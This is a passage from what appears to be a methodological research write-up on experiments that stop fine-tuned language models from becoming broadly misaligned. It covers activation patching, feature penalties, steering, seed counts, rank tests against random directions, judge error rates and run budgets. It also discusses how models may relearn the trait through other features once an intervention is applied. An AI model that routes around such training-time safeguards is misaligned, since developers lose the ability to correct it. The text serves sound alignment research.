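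They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another while both process the same text. For every token the misaligned model generated, they replaced the layer 20 activation with the starting model's and let the later layers run as usual. Misalignment fell from about 32% to zero, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The later layers therefore don't produce misalignment from the starting model's activations. When they patched only the prompt tokens, patching early layers reduced misalignment more than patching later ones.

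Patching the whole activation can't identify which features carry the misalignment. It also leaves a model close to the starting one, with only its last twelve layers changed, so good behaviour is not very surprising. It would be useful to also run the reverse patch, from the misaligned model into the starting one. If the starting model's later layers then gave misaligned answers, the change up to layer 20 would be enough to cause them.

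To test the third explanation, they repeated their search for features on the model in which misalignment had returned. They found new features at layer 20 that could induce misalignment in the starting model or reduce it in the misaligned one. The new features' average score, the sum of these two effects, was 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the original set. They then penalised all 100 old and new features together, and misalignment stayed lower at every epoch and strength.

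This is good evidence that other features at the same layer can take over, though the last step is confounded because the new set was five times as large as the old one. Size alone may explain the gain, as it did in the one-epoch runs. A control with 100 features from the original search would show whether the new ones mattered. The larger penalty may also have partly slowed learning, which can't be checked from the plot of these longer runs because it omits task fit.

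### What a one-epoch result can claim

A one-epoch result shows that a method suppresses misalignment for that amount of training, which is enough for a developer who will train for one epoch on similar data. It doesn't show that the method prevents the model from learning the trait. In *BLOCK-EM*, the difference between these two outcomes is large.

A longer test is to train both the treated and untreated models until held-out loss stops improving, evaluating them at every epoch. Plotting misalignment against held-out loss separates two kinds of failure. If the treated run follows the same curve as the untreated run but takes more training to do so, the treatment only slowed learning. If the treated run stays below that curve at first and then rises while the loss barely changes, the model has probably learned the trait in a way the treatment doesn't block. Held-out loss may rise again after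 several epochs as the model overfits, so checkpoints should be matched only while the loss is still falling, because the same loss can occur twice in one run.

Ablation and steering are open to the same rerouting because each acts on only one direction in the activation. Kaczér and colleagues' steering runs on harmful advice and Drake and Eberstadt's ablation run each lasted one epoch, so neither tested whether the protection survives longer training. Liu and colleagues' constraint did hold over ten epochs, perhaps because a model has fewer ways around a limit on the probabilities of whole answers than around a limit on internal features.

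## Number of runs, tuning effort and what each pattern of results shows

Thousands of answers from one fine-tuned model give a precise estimate of that model's misalignment rate, but the experimenter wants to know a method's effect across training runs. Measuring that requires several runs per condition and the same amount of tuning for every method.

### One run is one observation

When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona during medical training, misalignment over three seeds was 49.7 ± 1.6%, compared with 24.2 ± 2.5% without steering (mean ± standard deviation). The standard error of the difference depends on the number of runs:

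√(2.5²/3 + 1.6²/3) ≈ 1.7 points.

The difference of 25.5 points is about 15 standard errors. With so few runs, a 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.8 from the t distribution instead of the usual 2, which gives a range of 20.7 to 30.3 points.

Someone who had trained only the first seed would have seen rates of 24.0% and 51.2%, each from 800 answers. The standard error would then come from the answers:

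√(0.240 × 0.760/800 + 0.512 × 0.488/800) ≈ 2.3 points.

This gives an interval of about the same width, 4.6 points either way, but it covers only the answers that those two models might have given and leaves out the variation between seeds. Leaving it out makes little difference here, because sampling alone would make the measured rates vary by 1.5 to 1.8 points, and the actual spread between seeds is barely larger.

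In other experiments, leaving out the variation between seeds would be badly misleading. Liu and colleagues trained three student models on number sequences from a teacher that preferred whales, and sampled 10,000 answers from each student. The average whale rate was 26.6%. The sampling error for a single model at that rate is about 0.4 points, but the standard deviation between seeds was 38.4 points. That mean and spread are possible only if one student named whales about 71% of the time and the other two less than 10% each. Another table in the same paper gives 48.1 ± 29.7% for what appears to be the same condition, so even an average over three seeds can be far off.

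If R runs each give n answers, p is the misalignment rate and σ the true spread between seeds, the average has a variance of

σ²/R + p(1 − p)/(Rn).

Judging more answers per run shrinks only the second term. Suppose p is 20%, σ is 5 points, and the experimenter can judge 2,400 answers in total. The standard error is 5.1 points if all the answers come from one run, 3.0 points with three runs of 800 answers each, and 1.7 points with twelve runs of 200.

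The number of runs needed depends on how much measured rates vary between runs and on the difference the experimenter wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference D at the 5% level, each condition needs roughly 16s²/D² runs, where s is the standard deviation of the measured rates. The unsteered medical runs had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so detecting a 5-point difference takes four runs per condition, or five or six after allowing for the larger t multiplier. Liu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 15.7 points for one owl condition, and at that level detecting even a 10-point difference takes about 39 runs per condition. A few untreated runs are enough for a first estimate of s.

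Using the same seeds in every condition helps when a seed affects all conditions alike, because the experimenter can compare conditions within each seed before averaging. The published means and ranges for the steering experiment imply rises of 27.2, 26.2 and 23.1 points for the three seeds. The standard error of these differences is 1.2, but with only three of them it must be multiplied by 4.3. The resulting interval is 5.3 points either way, slightly wider than without pairing, though pairing becomes worthwhile with more seeds.

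### Questions and domains also vary

Each run produces 800 answers, 100 to each of only eight questions. Answers to the same question resemble one another, so they carry less information than answers to 800 different questions would. To account for this when comparing insecure with secure code, Drake and Eberstadt used a bootstrap that repeatedly draws questions at random with replacement, keeps the answers to each drawn question together, and recomputes the difference. The spread of the recomputed differences shows how much the result depends on the choice of questions.

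Error bars can also show variation between training domains rather than between runs. In the main trade-off plot for *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu average over six training domains and two seeds, and calculate the error bars by dividing the standard deviation between domains by √6. These bars help a reader guess what would happen in a seventh domain. They don't show how much a single domain's result would change with new seeds, and two seeds per domain are too few to estimate that well.

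A report should therefore state the number of seeds, questions and answers behind each result. Drake and Eberstadt do this in an appendix, where they also grade how firmly they claim each finding. Their grades don't follow the number of runs. The ablation experiment, with one seed per condition, has the top grade, "demonstrated within scope", while the steering result, which held in all three seeds, has a lower one.

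### Crossing random directions with seeds

The rate in a random-direction control depends on both the direction and the seed. Drake and Eberstadt drew a new random vector for each seed, so the range of 15.5% to 19.4% in their control mixes both kinds of variation. This design takes the least compute to estimate the average effect of a random vector. But it can't show whether some random vectors work much better than others, which matters because the target direction might do no better than an unusually effective random vector.

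To separate the effect of the direction from the effect of the seed, the experimenter trains a model for every combination of the two. Five directions and three seeds require 15 runs. If the rates differ mainly between directions, a single random control provides little evidence, and the experimenter should add directions. Adding seeds is more useful if most of the variation is between seeds.

A rank test then asks whether the target stands out among the random directions. Suppose the experimenter averages each direction over the same seeds and ranks the target along with m random directions. If the target were just another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any rank, so

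p = (1 + b)/(m + 1),

where b is the number of random directions that reduce misalignment at least as much as the target. With 19 random directions, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. If a single random direction does as well as the target, the p-value is already 0.10. Training more seeds doesn't lower the minimum, though it makes it less likely that a random direction wins by luck.

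The target must have the same number of runs in the ranking as each control. If runs differed only by chance, and the experimenter compared the best of three target runs with one run from each of 19 random controls, the target would rank first 14% of the time (3/22) instead of 5% (1/20).

The test makes no assumption about how the rates are distributed, but it ignores the size of the gap, so three random directions can never give a p-value below 0.25, however large the gap. In the medical experiment, the average with the persona subtracted was more than 31 points above that of the random runs. If rates under random vectors follow a normal distribution, the three control runs predict with 95% confidence that a new random run would fall within about 11 points of their average. The persona vector is clearly different if that assumption is roughly right. For a gap of a few points, the experimenter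 can't rely on the assumption and needs the 19 directions.

For ablation, the random directions in the ranking also have to be size-matched, or the target will win too easily.

### Equal tuning effort

A method tried at more settings has more chances to look good by luck. Suppose two methods are equally effective at every setting, and measured rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the best of three settings looks 2.5 points better than the method really is, and the best of nine looks 4.5 points better. The method tried at nine settings therefore appears 2 points better than the one tried at three.

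The same problem arose earlier in domain generalisation, where researchers train an image classifier on some kinds of pictures, such as photographs and cartoons, so that it also works on an unseen kind, such as sketches. Many papers reported methods that beat ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) gave every method the same random search over 20 settings and repeated the whole study three times. Under these conditions, no method beat well-tuned ordinary training by more than one point. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

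Their benchmark, DomainBed, became a standard test for the field, and later methods achieved larger gains on it. *SWAD* (Cha and colleagues, 2021), which averages the weights over part of a training run, improved accuracy by 1.6 points on average. It uses no information about which domain a picture comes from, so one of the clearer advances came from a general regulariser. The finding is therefore a warning about weak baselines, but it doesn't prove that targeted methods can't work.

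For fine-tuning interventions, equal tuning effort means trying the same number of settings for every method, including the target direction and the KL penalty, over ranges that run from almost no effect to an obvious loss of task fit. Choosing the layer, the extraction method or the set of features also counts as tuning.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched their KL baseline reasonably well, testing zero and eight strengths from 0.01 to 1. But they tested nothing between 0.01 and 0.1, and Kaczér and colleagues found that a strength of 0.03 worked almost as well as steering on insecure code. The gap may not matter, because the two implementations may scale the penalty differently, but a finer grid would show whether it does. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tuned *BLOCK-EM* more extensively. Its strongest published result comes from one of 15 further feature sets, each with its own strength sweep. For test-time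 steering, they tried two variants and reported the better one.

### Choosing settings without seeing the answer

Equal tuning effort doesn't help if the experimenter picks the setting with the least misalignment and then reports the same misalignment score used to pick it. The experimenter should choose the setting using only data that don't reveal the side behaviour, such as held-out task loss, coherence and unrelated skills. They can take the strongest setting that meets the fit level and capability cap fixed in advance, train fresh seeds with it, and measure their misalignment once.

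The search for a target direction also needs its own prompts, separate from those used for evaluation. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used 44 prompts to select their features and another 29 to evaluate the trained models, and checked automatically that no prompt appeared in both sets. Strong penalties reduced misalignment more on the 44 selection prompts than on the 29 new ones. A search through hundreds of features will favour some that happen to suit the selection prompts, so evaluating on the same prompts would have overstated the reduction in misalignment.

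Selection and evaluation are still linked in two ways. Qwen2.5-72B, which judged answers during the feature search, is also one of the two judges in the final evaluation, so features selected because of its quirks could still score well. Reporting the other judge's rates separately would test this. The paper also describes no separate set of prompts for choosing the penalty strength. The full published sweep shows that the result doesn't depend on one lucky strength, but the headline reduction of 93% at a strength of 13,000 may still be slightly overstated.

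### Errors by the judge

If a judge wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless answers and misses a fraction m of misaligned ones, it turns a true rate p into

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

If the judge wrongly flags 2% of aligned responses (f) and misses 10% of misaligned ones (m), true misalignment rates of 20% and 5% are measured as 19.6% and 6.4%. Error rates that are the same in every condition shrink the difference between conditions but can't create one. They matter most when the true rate is near zero, since this judge would flag 2% of responses from a perfectly aligned model.

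Drake and Eberstadt compared 100 of their judge's decisions with human ratings and found no disagreement. However, the judge's error rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is as large as the difference in their ablation experiment. A false difference can arise if the judge errs more often in one condition, for instance because one model writes shorter answers or more code. To guard against this, people can rate a sample of answers from each condition without knowing which run produced them.

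### A minimal and a full set of runs

The counts below are for one model and one dataset. A pilot run is a single-seed run used to choose a setting. For an ablation, "strength" can mean the fraction of the component removed or the number of layers treated.

| Condition | Minimal set | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated, with saved checkpoints | 3 | 5 |
| Untreated at a lower learning rate, for equal fit | – | 5 |
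| Target direction | 3 | 5 |
| Size-matched random directions | 3 (a new one per seed) | 38 (19 directions × 2 seeds) |
| A meaningful direction, such as sentiment | – | 5 |
| Opposite sign, or ablation that keeps the average | – | 5 |
| KL penalty on the training data | 3 | 5 |
| KL penalty on harmless prompts | – | 5 |
| Harmless examples added to the data | – | 5 |
| Target and untreated, trained for longer | – | 6 (3 seeds each) |
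| Pilot runs | 6 (3 strengths for the target and for KL) | 35 (5 strengths for each of 7 conditions) |
| **Total** | **18** | **119** |

Seven conditions in the full set have pilots: the target, one random direction, the meaningful direction, the lower learning rate, both KL penalties and the added data. The minimal set uses checkpoints from the untreated runs in place of a run that learned more slowly. Both sets should include evaluations of the treated models with the intervention switched back on and of the untreated models with the vector subtracted, which require no further training.

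The minimal set can detect only large effects. With three runs per condition, all the treated runs would score better than all the untreated runs 1 time in 20 even if the treatment did nothing. Three runs are enough to detect a steering effect of 25 points, but not to distinguish a method that leaves 2% misalignment from one that leaves 4%.

An experimenter who is short of compute should first cut the second seed for the random directions, which saves 19 runs without changing the rank test's minimum p-value. The next cut should be the longer runs, unless the experimenter wants to claim lasting prevention, and the one after that should be most of the random directions. Reducing these from 19 to five means giving up the rank test, but five still show roughly how much random directions vary. Repeated seeds for the target and untreated runs should be the last cut, because no other comparison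 can be interpreted without them.

An experimenter who can't complete even 18 runs has to ask a narrower question. A developer choosing a defence can keep the KL penalty and drop the random directions, while a researcher who claims to have found the mechanism should keep the random directions and drop the KL penalty.

Switching to a smaller model saves more than any of these cuts, but it is only useful if that model shows the side behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt found that fine-tuning on insecure code produced at most about 2% misalignment in 7B and 14B models at every adapter rank, and that misalignment rose sharply only at 32B. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice did misalign the 7B model, so changing the dataset can make the smaller model usable.

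### Reading a pattern of results

Before looking at the results, the experimenter should set a margin, such as 3 points, and count two methods as matching if the whole 95% interval for their difference lies within it. A non-significant difference isn't enough. For example, Liu and colleagues' constraint and a KL penalty at a strength of 2 had indistinguishable misalignment rates, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 15 points in favour of the constraint to 9 points in favour of KL, which is far too wide to call them equal.

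The patterns below assume that the untreated runs show plenty of misalignment and each condition has enough seeds to separate a real difference from chance.

| Pattern | What it supports | Run that would settle the remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Target and random directions both help, by similar amounts | A general effect of perturbing the model, or slower learning. The choice of direction has no support. | An untreated run at a lower learning rate with the same fit. If it helps as much, slower learning is enough to explain the result. |
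| Only the target helps, but task fit falls | The direction affects training, perhaps only by obstructing the task. | The target at a weaker strength, compared with an untreated run of equal fit. |
| The target matches KL at equal fit | The target direction has no practical advantage over a general restraint. It may still work by a different route. | A size-matched random direction. If it fails at equal fit, the direction matters even though a developer doesn't need it. |
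| The target beats every control at equal fit and equal capability loss | Training relied on this direction, for this model, dataset and length of training. | The same comparison after several more epochs, to see whether the model finds another route. |
| The target makes things worse and random directions don't | The direction matters, but the intervention pushes the weights toward the trait. | The opposite sign for steering, or for ablation a version that keeps the average component in place. |
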